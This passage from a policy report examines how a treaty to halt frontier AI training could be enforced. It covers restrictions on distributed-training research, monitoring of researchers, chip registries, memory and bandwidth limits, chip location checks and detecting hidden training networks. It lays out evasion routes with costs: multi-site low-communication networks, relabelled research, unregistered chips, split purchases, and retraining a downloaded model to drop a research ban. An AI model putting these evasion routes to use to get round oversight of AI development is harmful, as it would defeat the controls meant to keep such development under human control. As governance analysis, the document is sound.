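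The State Department's distinction between paper and code would be of little use here. Restricting code might slow the spread of complicated network software, but anyone who could read the DiLoCo paper could reproduce its method. Rules about running an unregistered training network would be easier to defend legally than rules about describing one.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies put a secrecy order on a patent application that affects national security. Scher and colleagues write that the inventor can lose the patent and the right to disclose, publish or even use the invention. The government has issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography over the decades.

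A secrecy order is much harsher than a refused grant, but it only works if an inventor applies for a patent before publishing. Academics and open-source developers often publish without applying first. A company that planned to sell a method would have more reason to apply, although it could keep the method as a trade secret instead. If inventors expected secrecy orders, some would publish early to avoid them, which would defeat the orders' purpose. The orders would therefore be useful mainly for a few commercial inventions that nobody outside the company has seen.

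### Criminal penalties and the hydrogen bomb article

Article IX of the draft requires each government to impose penalties that are proportionate and severe enough to deter violations. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which sets fines and imprisonment for disclosing nuclear secrets. They also suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity, though improving an optimiser would hardly count as such an attempt.

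The Atomic Energy Act also contains the most far-reaching American restriction on knowledge. It covers all data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons unless the government decides that publication is safe. People call this information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. *‘Born Classified’* (Goodale, 1979) explained that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

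The government tested the rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, spent six months figuring out how a hydrogen bomb works. He read public sources, visited weapons plants and interviewed employees. The magazine planned to publish his account to protest against secrecy, and the government asked a federal court to stop it.

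Judge Robert Warren agreed in March, though his ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) accepted that this was a drastic step and, as far as he knew, the first of its kind in American history. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, because building one takes a large industry and many skilled people. He mentioned that French physicists in the 1930s had left a basic step out of their equation for a chain reaction, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He concluded that courts could later correct an injustice to a magazine but could not undo a nuclear war.

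The magazine asked Warren to reconsider, partly because two secret weapons reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (June 1979), Warren rejected the argument that the secret was already public. In his view, the government's mistake in declassifying the reports had not put them in the public domain. Other articles had only speculated about parts of the design, whereas Morland gave a full and accurate account.

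The injunction lasted about six months. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, had worked out a design of his own without seeing Morland's. A Wisconsin newspaper published his letter about it in September 1979, and the government dropped its case. Morland's article appeared in the November issue. Because no higher court ruled on the dispute, other judges don't have to follow Warren's decision.

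The case shows that a court might stop people from combining published facts into something more dangerous than any of them alone. A government could use the same argument against a guide that combines compressed updates, pipelines and fault tolerance into complete instructions for building a hidden network. It could also argue that publishing the guide could save a rival time.

In most other respects, nuclear weapons are a poor comparison. According to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, Congress continued strict controls dating from the wartime project to build the bomb, but research on distributed training began in the open. Warren's second ruling wouldn't help a government suppress DiLoCo, because Google's researchers published it deliberately and in full. Warren also relied on a specific federal law, and no such law exists for AI training methods.

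Harm would also be harder to prove. Warren found a threat of grave, direct and immediate harm. If Rahman's simulation is right, even perfect methods would help a network at 10^24 FLOP only a little. A judge might see a much more serious threat in a method that could turn home computers into a frontier-scale network.

The lawsuit may even have helped anyone who wanted the design. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that officials' court statements had in effect confirmed that Morland was right. Evaders could similarly learn from a prosecution over a training method that the method works.

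Prison sentences would probably deter researchers who have careers, employers and known addresses, but would do much less to deter an anonymous programmer or someone in a country outside the agreement. A fair law would also have to require that the accused knew the work was restricted, which would be difficult to prove while the definition remained vague.

### How Article IX would monitor researchers

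To enforce a law against secret research, governments would also need a way to detect it. Article IX would have each government create or empower an agency that knows the researchers working close to restricted subjects and tells them where the limits are. The same agency would impose the penalties, which could make people reluctant to ask it for advice, so a government might want to keep advisers and investigators apart.

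The Research Controls division would add international checks. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview people who used to work on restricted subjects or now work on related ones. Each researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. International nuclear inspectors already interview the operators of nuclear sites. But under this proposal, a Chinese official might question a Californian engineer about a competitor's unpublished ideas, and the engineer's employer would have good reason to worry that the official was seeking other information too.

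The division could also track where these people work. The treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have monitored their "whereabouts" too, but Scher and colleagues left that word out. Job records might show that several specialists in low-communication training had left for the same obscure company, but not that someone with an ordinary job was working on a restricted method in the evening.

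The third measure is to place American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations, such as former AI companies and projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. American nuclear power stations already have two resident government inspectors each. Scher gives the example of OpenAI promising to stop training frontier models and work only on products, with on-site auditors checking that it does. This could work at Google or Pluralis, but a loose group of volunteers who meet online has no office where auditors could be placed.

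Article IX requires a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. These are quite likely in this field, because an engineer who makes a data centre more reliable may find a method that works equally well across hidden sites. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the procedures that the US Department of Energy uses for sensitive data. Article IX doesn't promise that people who report accidental discoveries will escape punishment, so an engineer might delete the results and say nothing.

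The draft has one check that doesn't depend on people's honesty, because inspectors would verify that supervised runs use only approved methods. They could read the code, but they could also measure the results. By the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted, doubling the computing used, with the model and the amount of text in proportion, reduces the loss by about 3.4%:

2^(−0.0985/2) ≈ 0.966.

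If a supervised model did 3.4% better than the approved method should allow, the developer might have found an improvement equivalent to doubling the computing power. Better training text could also explain the difference, so the inspectors would need to examine the data.

Low-communication methods reach about the same loss with far less communication, so they would not show up this way. Inspectors would have to look at the traffic between chips, where the difference would be obvious. For the same amount of computing, ordinary training sends about 3,000 times as much data as a method that compresses its updates 150-fold and exchanges them every 20 steps. However, the check covers only runs that developers submit for approval, and most experiments on new methods would fall below 10^22 FLOP.

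Barnett and colleagues rate governments' technical readiness to track key researchers as high and their readiness to monitor research activities as medium. "High" means only that there is no technological obstacle. In his 2025 talk, Scher called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the measures as a "kitchen sink approach".

### How many people would need monitoring

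Interviews and job tracking are practical only if the number of people is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in the announcements or reports for six models, then roughly doubled that number to allow for companies that publish no names. They also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

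These figures are rough. Three months earlier, Scher had estimated that the top companies had 1,000 or 2,000 technical staff, and that including hardware companies and others would bring the total to about 100,000. But Scher and colleagues count around a million employees at the hardware companies alone.

The table shows how many full-time officials a government or treaty body would need to interview everyone once a year. It assumes that each interview takes two officials half a day and that each official works 220 days a year.

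| Group | Estimated number of people | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 23 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 320 |
| Employees of major AI hardware companies | 1 million | 4,500 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million (the estimate ranges from millions to tens of millions) | 45,000 |

The figure of 5,000 may suit a ban on frontier models, which take large teams and huge data centres to develop. Even for these models, only a few hundred people may be critical. DeepSeek-V3 had 199 listed authors, and the head of an Amazon research laboratory estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model.

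A list of researchers at frontier companies would be a poor guide to who works on distributed training. It would include Google's researchers but miss many of the people behind INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, who work at small start-ups and universities. They also don't need a frontier company's equipment, as Barnett's study of pretraining improvements showed.

The conference figure is closer to the number of people who could develop a new method, though most attendees work on other subjects and some capable programmers never attend. A few hundred officials could interview all 70,000, but they would find it harder to tell who had done something wrong when the evidence might be a few lines of code. Scher and colleagues recognise a similar problem with new kinds of AI, which a few researchers could develop on ordinary hardware. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret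 projects but are less confident about small ones.

### Paying researchers to do other work

A government can also make lawful work more attractive. After the Soviet Union collapsed, other countries worried that its nuclear scientists would sell their skills. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, kept many of them employed on peaceful projects and in contact with scientists abroad. Scher and colleagues use it as a precedent for incentives and for tracking where specialists work. They also cite the secret American programme that recruited German rocket engineers after the Second World War.

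People who know how to train models over slow connections could do useful permitted work, such as helping hospitals train diagnostic tools on private records, making large data centres more reliable, or testing how well inspectors detect hidden networks. Paying 5,000 people $300,000 each would cost $1.5 billion a year, and paying 70,000 would cost $21 billion. The first sum is modest for an agreement between great powers, and a programme for specialists in distributed training alone could be much smaller.

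Money would have less influence than it had in the 1990s, when many Soviet scientists had lost a reliable income. AI researchers are in demand, and some own shares or tokens that could be worth a fortune. Others do the work because they believe everyone should be able to build AI, and a salary wouldn't change their minds. Payment would probably work best for people who lost their jobs because of the agreement. It would also give them a reason other than fear to stay in touch with the authorities.

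### How the restriction could fail

Someone may rediscover a banned method independently, as Hansen did with the hydrogen bomb. This seems likely for distributed training because researchers already share starting points such as federated averaging, DiLoCo and error feedback. The authorities would notice rediscoveries if unconnected people reported the same accidental discovery or asked for permission to study the same idea. Repeated reports would suggest that the ban was only delaying the method's spread. A delay can still be valuable, as Warren argued, but a government would need to know roughly how long it would last.

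An anonymous release would be easier to notice but harder to deal with. Someone would post a paper or program under a false name, and officials would learn about it on the same day as everyone else. They could ask websites to remove it, but a short method would already be on thousands of computers. After that, the government could only estimate how much the method helps an evader and adjust its rules on hardware.

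Researchers might also move to a country outside the agreement. Employment records would show a cluster of resignations, and papers from a new laboratory abroad would follow. The draft would make it hard for that country to buy AI chips from members, which limits the models it could train but not the methods it could publish. Scher compares the problem with the measures that stop American intelligence officers and soldiers from defecting. Those people accepted restrictions when they took the job, but a graduate student who published on DiLoCo in 2025 did not, so stopping the student from emigrating would be a much more serious infringement of liberty.

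Relabelling is probably the easiest way for researchers to continue restricted work while keeping an ordinary career. A team could describe a method for hidden networks as medical research or as a way to make data centres more reliable. Auditors could compare the stated purpose with the experiments. Researchers on a hospital project have little reason to train a general language model with billions of parameters, and a team working on data centres has little reason to test connections of 100 megabits per second. Less obvious cases would depend on the auditors' technical judgement, so a treaty body would need to employ some of the same specialists it was monitoring.

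AI systems could make this monitoring less relevant by doing the research themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct this system and set the company's research priorities.

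Neither report is specifically about distributed training, but the field seems well suited to automation. Small experiments need little compute, and a program can score each new method by its loss and the amount of data it sends. One person with enough AI agents might do the work of a team, in which case the number of researchers would be a poor measure of how much research was happening.

Inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was using an existing model for AI research, which Scher expects to be much harder than tracking people. Signs might include a model that ran for weeks on a registered cluster, wrote training code and launched hundreds of small experiments. Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use partly because, they said, those models did not obviously seem able, as of August 2025, to advance superintelligence much through their own work. The companies' reports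 make that judgement look out of date, at least for their best models.

One response, suggested by Barnett and colleagues, is for developers to add a ban on accelerating AI research to their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. They rate this as technically ready. The ban could work for a model that people can use only through a company's website, where the company can also watch for violations. But someone who downloads a model could retrain it to ignore the ban, probably with far less computing power than the draft's limit on post-training allows, and run it on a few unregistered chips.

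### The civil-liberties objection

These measures would restrict people who have done nothing dangerous. A researcher could lose the right to publish a mathematical idea, have to report a change of job, and face questions from a foreign government about work that was legal when they did it. Barnett and colleagues also list monitoring researchers' computers as a possible measure. Some people would avoid permitted subjects such as federated learning to avoid attention from the authorities, and a repressive government could use its list of AI researchers to control them for other reasons.

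Even fairly accurate interviews would cast suspicion on many innocent people. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 70,000 conference attendees secretly did banned research, and interviews exposed half of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. The authorities would then suspect 35 offenders and about 700 innocent people, so they would have to search, monitor or question about 20 innocent people for every offender they found.

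Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring of researchers, and propose to limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also argue that the race to superintelligence is a greater threat to freedom, and point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. In his talk, Scher similarly called a ban on AI research "only a little crazy" because governments already forbid some research in other fields.

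Precedent shows that a government can do these things, but that doesn't mean it should do them here. Most people who work with nuclear secrets chose a job that requires clearance. The proposed restrictions would apply, possibly for decades, to students, hobbyists and academics in a field that has always been open. Control by several countries also gives an individual little protection if those countries are the United States and China and both want the information.

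The best argument for accepting these drawbacks, similar to Warren's, is that people can repeal a bad law but can't recover from extinction. This argument is strongest for research that could lead directly to superintelligence. Restricting research on another modest improvement to DiLoCo would bring much less benefit for the same loss of freedom. Warren also thought the public could debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build a hydrogen bomb. Public debate about distributed training depends more on technical details, because critics can't check estimates of what evaders could do, such as Rahman's, if the methods behind them are secret.

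## Setting the hardware rules that support the restriction

A ban on new research wouldn't stop the two-site network in Rahman's simulation, which could pass 10^24 FLOP with methods that are already public. But its owner would still need chips, so MIRI's draft agreement is meant to make it hard to hide enough of them from inspectors. How well this works depends first on which sets of chips owners have to declare.

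### What counts as a cluster

The registration rule applies to a "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues measure capacity by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840 on 16-bit numbers. The result is the same on 8-bit numbers (1,980 × 8), so owners can't reduce their total by using lower precision. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and can stay undeclared, but a third in the same building would make them a covered cluster.

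Chips count as one cluster if they are physically in the same place. The draft sets no maximum distance between them and has no rule on ownership. If three start-ups each keep eight H100s in a shared office building, their chips might therefore count as a cluster that none of them controls. A drafter would have to settle both points.

Chips in separate machines also count together if the total bandwidth between the machines is more than 25 gigabits per second. MIRI says this is slower than the connections inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so ordinary people wouldn't break the rule by accident. Low-communication training makes this threshold far too high. The simulated network that reaches 10^25 FLOP has 34 sites with 100-megabit lines, which total only 3.4 gigabits per second, and it would take 250 such sites to reach the threshold.

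The last part of the definition, on chips "networked to perform workloads together", makes the 34-site network illegal, but as MIRI puts it, "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". An inspector might find 16 H100s in a workshop, but anyone may own that many without declaring them. The offence is running workloads on them jointly with chips elsewhere, which the owner can deny. The clause is useful to a prosecutor who already has evidence of a network, but it doesn't help inspectors find one.

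The same clause could also catch harmless projects. The draft's definition of AI chips includes graphics processors, and the cards of Folding@home's volunteers together far exceeded the limit. Read literally, the clause would have required the volunteers to move their cards to a declared facility. Limiting the clause to AI workloads would avoid this.

### The limit on memory

Scher and colleagues originally considered memory less important than speed. Rahman's simulation showed a gap in this approach, because 50 A100s fit under the speed limit but have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. In April 2026 MIRI changed the definition so that a cluster also needs registration if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s.

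An unregistered site can now have only as many chips as the stricter of the speed and memory limits allows. For the A100, the speed limit allows 50 chips (15,840 / 312, rounded down) and the memory limit allows 16 (1,280 / 80), so the maximum is 16. The table applies the same calculation to other chips, using the speeds and memory sizes in Rahman's paper.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips allowed by speed alone | Chips allowed by both limits | Speed of the largest unregistered site, in H100-equivalents |
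|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 50 | 16 | 5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 26 | 10 | 6 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 144 GB | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia B200 class | 192 GB | 7 | 6 | 14 |
| Google TPU v6e | 32 GB | 17 | 17 | 16 |

Rahman estimates that the memory limit cuts the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. To get an equally good model, an evader would need about five times as many sites, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI's blog post also gives five times as many sites, but says the change "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training a frontier-scale model. The two cost estimates may refer to training runs of different sizes. As a rough check, five times as many sites with 16 A100s each instead of 50 would need 5 × 16 / 50 = 1.6 times as many chips, which is between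 the two estimates. The number of sites probably matters more than the price, since each one needs premises and people to maintain it.

The amendment does not affect the smallest illegal run. The two sites that reach 10^24 FLOP have exactly 1,280 gigabytes each, so they stay unregistered and still cost $1.6 million.

The memory limit also does less against an evader with good internet connections. At 300 megabits per second, Rahman's cheapest network for 10^25 FLOP has 23 sites of 16 H100s and costs $18.6 million. At 1 gigabit per second, it has 16 such sites and costs $12.9 million. Both networks already comply with the limit. Their models would be somewhat worse than the one from the original 34-site network, with quality-adjusted compute of 4.5 × 10^24 and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6.4 × 10^24. The memory limit therefore raises costs mainly for evaders who have slow connections or want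 a better model.

### How the limits age

The memory limit works well against the A100 because that chip has an unusually large amount of memory for its speed. The H100 has about 81 gigabytes for every quadrillion operations per second, and B200-class chips have about 85, so the limit only reduces the number of B200-class chips allowed from seven to six. If future chips have less memory relative to their speed, the limit will have no effect on them.

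Better software could also weaken the rule. At 12 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes can hold a model with at most 107 billion parameters. A training method that needed only 6 bytes per parameter would double that limit on the same hardware. Research that saves memory could therefore undermine the rule just as research that saves bandwidth does, but the draft's clause on distributed training doesn't mention memory-saving research.

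The speed limit will gradually affect more people. Few individuals could afford the $500,000 that 16 H100s cost in 2025. If chip speed per dollar keeps rising 37% a year, the current rate in Rahman's paper, the same capacity will cost about $100,000 in 2030 and $21,000 in 2035. If the agreement slowed improvement to the 6% a year that Rahman assumes, the price in 2035 would still be around $280,000. One server with eight B200s already exceeds the limit, which used to allow two full servers. A treaty limit therefore needs regular review, both to keep it effective and to avoid catching ordinary owners.

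### Finding the chips that already exist

Officials would have 120 days under the draft to find every covered cluster. They would compare owners' reports with sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They could also interview data-centre technicians or pose as buyers on the black market. Scher and colleagues suggest that a government could encourage owners to come forward by buying their chips, or by offering cheap electricity to those who house them in a monitored facility.

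The search timeline in an appendix to the same draft is much longer. Authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the clusters between 16 and 100 would take up to two years. This order makes sense for securing most of the world's chips, because they are in relatively few buildings, but it leaves the small sites until last. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days. Someone with a hidden cluster of nearly that size could finish six illegal runs in two years without using distributed training.

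Rahman considers a chip registry especially effective against distributed training, which needs extra chips. The largest simulated network, with 75,296 chips, would be hard to build from unregistered chips, but the 10^25 network needs only 544. A registry that covered 99.9% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in late 2025 would still miss enough chips for 28 networks of that size. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and a registry based on official sales would not show who has them.

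New chips are much easier to track. The draft's factory monitors would watch the production of memory as well as processors, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen plants made the most advanced classes of chip in 2023, and believes a registry needs engineering work but no new science.

However, the draft's register lists only covered clusters. For smaller sets of chips, governments have to make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when someone collects enough for a cluster. Scher and colleagues don't require registration of every loose chip because they expect few chips to be unaccounted for once the clusters are registered. But a secret training network could consist entirely of loose chips. A better rule might record every data-centre chip individually while letting small owners keep theirs at home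 or in the office.

### Chips that report where they are

A registry records where a chip should be, and location verification could check whether it is there. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem nearer. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. According to estimates that Ansari cites, a few dozen servers would be enough, and the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

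The location is only approximate, because each millisecond of uncertainty in the round-trip time adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty in distance. The method can show that a chip is probably in Germany, but not which building it is in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see this imprecision as an advantage for privacy. The method suits export controls, which mostly depend on the country, but it wouldn't reveal that 16 chips had moved from a university to a warehouse in the same city.

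A determined owner could also extract the secret key and put it in another device, which would then answer from the approved location. MIRI notes that current chips are not built to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

Rahman argues that if a large number of chips went silent, the authorities would notice even if they didn't know where the chips had gone. This would work for tens of thousands of chips but less well for 544. Meta's experience with Llama 3.1-405B works out at one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 15.7 million chips would have about 7,500 failures a day, so a few hundred missing chips would stand out only if owners had to account for each one. The draft partly does this by counting broken chips it covers as working until inspectors have certified their destruction.

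### Chips that need a licence to run

Offline licensing would go further by making a chip useless once its digital licence expired. Each licence would last for a set time, and the authorities would renew it only if the owner complied with the rules. In one design Ansari describes, an expired licence cuts the chip to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later, so the basic idea has a commercial precedent, but a version that could withstand a hostile government still needs research.

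A related proposal, called Fixed Set, would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. Rahman writes that this would directly block the communication DiLoCo needs, but whether it would depends on how fast chips could still communicate outside the group. An American proposal that Ansari mentions would have allowed almost 1 gigabyte per second, about 80 times as fast as the 100-megabit lines in Rahman's simulation. Restrictions designed to stop ordinary training would therefore barely affect low-communication training.

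None of this would help much with the chips people already own. Scher and colleagues estimate that robust versions would take two to five years to develop. They are optimistic that governments could then add them to existing chips within one to two years, provided they already knew where the chips were. But governments wouldn't know about an evader's chips. Software updates could add basic location tracking to some chips sooner, but an owner could refuse to install them.

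Rahman expects the gap to last as long as today's chips remain useful. That gives regulators a reason to watch research on mixing old and new chips, even though most of that research is meant to make data centres more efficient.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling to China and doesn't limit training. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to vote on that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

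In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account.

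Eastland reports that Nvidia will require "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. Tracking therefore seems practical when the customer cooperates, but it is unclear whether it would work against an owner who has physical access to the chip and wants to cheat.

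The committee's version of the bill gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, and Eastland's sources say the text has changed little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the department could choose periodic audits instead of electronic tracking, which might give owners time to move chips before the auditors arrive. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years. Rehman has no legal background but quotes the relevant passages in full.

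The bill would help a future training agreement mainly by giving governments experience with tracking. It would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. The tracking requirement applies to chips that someone exports or transfers abroad. It would miss old chips abroad that nobody moves and chips that stay in the United States, which an American evader could use to build a secret network.

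### Why a cap on internet speed would fail

If sites need to exchange data, a government might try to slow their connections. Rahman calculated the cheapest network that could reach 10^25 FLOP at each of several connection speeds.

| Connection at each site | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | $13 million |
| 300 megabits per second | 23 | $19 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 34 | $31 million |
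| 30 megabits per second | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

The average American connection in April 2026 offered 310 megabits per second for downloads and 57 for uploads. A network limited to those speeds would cost the same $31 million as one with 100-megabit lines, so a cap at the average would achieve nothing. A cap of 30 megabits per second would raise an evader's cost to about four times as much, but only a cap of around 10, less than a fifth of the average upload speed, would make the cost prohibitive for most private groups. A cap that low would hurt everybody who works from home or sends large files.

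A narrower cap wouldn't solve the problem. Inspectors can't examine every broadband customer, and an evader could place sites among ordinary homes. Fast internet costs little compared with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips, so an evader would pay for any available exemption or extra line. Better compression would also let evaders use slower lines. Rahman rates the burden of bandwidth caps as "extreme" and doesn't recommend them.

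Slowing the connections inside declared data centres is much more reasonable because inspectors already know where those chips are. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to anything outside it. The chips could still run a chatbot, since 100,000 tokens per second at 4 bytes each is only about 3 megabits per second. Ordinary training with other groups would need around 340 gigabits per second if the group trained on a million tokens per step at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

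Compressing the updates 150-fold and sending them every 20 steps would reduce that to about 112 megabits per second, which a tight cap would still block. If the groups exchanged these compressed updates only every 500 steps, they would need about 4.5 megabits per second, hardly more than the chatbot uses. Such infrequent and heavily compressed exchanges might damage the model, but inspectors would still have to set the cap with the best known methods in mind.

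### Lower limits and gaming cards

If governments lowered the registration limit to 8 H100-equivalents, a single unregistered site would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP instead of two. An evader could respond by using four sites instead of two. According to the trend Charles and colleagues measured, doubling the number of replicas this way would require only about 18% more computing. If the memory limit also fell by half, each site would hold a smaller model. However, lower limits would require officials to look for many more small clusters.

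A lower limit could help more with post-training. One H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed performs about 6.2 × 10^22 operations in two years. To stop a single unregistered site from reaching the 10^23 limit in that time, the threshold would have to fall to

10^23 / (6.2 × 10^22) ≈ 1.6 H100-equivalents.

Four or five good gaming computers have about that much speed. Governments can therefore enforce the limit on post-training through registration only if they are willing to register some people's home computers.

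They would find it hard to justify that today. Machines like those in the middle stages of Pluralis-8B have a nominal speed of about 0.37 H100-equivalents, so exceeding the current limit takes more than 40 of them. MIRI considers most consumer graphics cards too weak to need monitoring for now, but expects governments to revise this assessment as algorithms improve.

The memory limit might not cover gaming cards, because MIRI describes its change as a limit on high-bandwidth memory and gaming cards use a slower type. But the amended definition says "accelerator memory", and under that wording a film studio with 54 older gaming cards of 24 gigabytes each would exceed the limit. Rahman intends to leave such studios out, so the definition should say "high-bandwidth memory".

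Sellers could report orders of more than perhaps 40 gaming cards, without recording every customer. This might expose someone secretly equipping several sites, though a careful buyer could spread the orders out. Reporting wouldn't affect a project that asked thousands of volunteers to use cards they already owned. A government would have to deal with that project's organiser under the clause on chips that perform workloads together.

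### The burden on lawful owners

Rahman rates the burden of a chip registry and a memory limit as low. This is fair for most people, who own nothing close to 16 H100s, and probably for big cloud companies, which could keep their chips where they are and already record how customers use them. The rules would be a much greater burden on a university laboratory or start-up with three servers.

Scher and colleagues don't think it would be too onerous for such owners to move their chips to a larger facility, because many people already use rented computers remotely. But a laboratory that studies the hardware itself, for example by measuring chips' power use, needs the chips nearby. Repairs would also be slower. At Meta's failure rate, a laboratory with 24 H100s would have a hardware failure about every three months. The draft's 14-day notice rule would apply each time the laboratory sent a chip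 away, and the laboratory couldn't sell a dead chip's parts without permission.

Governments could reduce these costs by letting small laboratories keep their chips in place with a camera and occasional visits, and by approving routine repairs in advance. In the United States, the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Buying 24 H100s would cost about $750,000 at 2025 prices.

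Owners might also object that the rules are unfair. The draft allows less intrusive inspections for military and intelligence data centres, although a state that wanted to cheat could hide its work there. Scher and colleagues accept that this difference in treatment could weaken support for the agreement.

Licences raise a larger problem because whoever renews them can switch off other people's computers. Ansari expects many countries to reject a system that gives one government this power. Several governments could share the decision, but nobody has worked out in detail how. A hospital that runs a diagnostic model on licensed chips would need to know that a diplomatic dispute or a missed renewal couldn't shut the model down.

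## Detecting, proving and stopping an illegal training network

Hardware rules can force an evader to use many small sites, but they don't reveal where those sites are. Investigators would need a lead, permission to enter, evidence of what the chips had been used for, and a way to stop the rest of the network. Rahman rates how well six measures would work against private groups and against states.

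| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and nobody has tested the measures against a hidden training network. No measure rates "high" against a state, which can protect its secret laboratory from its own police and tax inspectors. Rahman rates traffic monitoring as very weak against everyone.

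### Purchase and financial records

Rahman expects financial investigators to be good at finding distributed training, because they already look for people who split up bank deposits to avoid being reported. The simulated network that matches the computing used to train Llama 3.1-405B needs $441 million of hardware, and a private buyer in a market economy would struggle to hide that much spending. But the network that reaches 10^24 FLOP needs only 32 chips and $1.6 million, and a university department could easily place an order of that size.

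Chip smuggling is the closest real test of purchase records, and the results are not very encouraging. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China (Asianet Newsable). Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of over $100 million each (Mangalorean.com, *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but maintained that the company had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them (The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

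Each of those eight networks handled more than three times the value of all the hardware in Rahman's 10^25 network. The prosecutions show that investigators can trace large illegal purchases, but a training run might be over before they do.

Smugglers also have to get chips across a border illegally, whereas an evader inside a member state could buy 16 H100s lawfully and would break the law only by using them together with chips elsewhere. Investigators would therefore have to notice that one buyer was behind several lawful purchases. An individual seller would see only its own sales, but a central office that received every seller's records could look for shared bank accounts, directors or delivery addresses.

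### Whistleblowers

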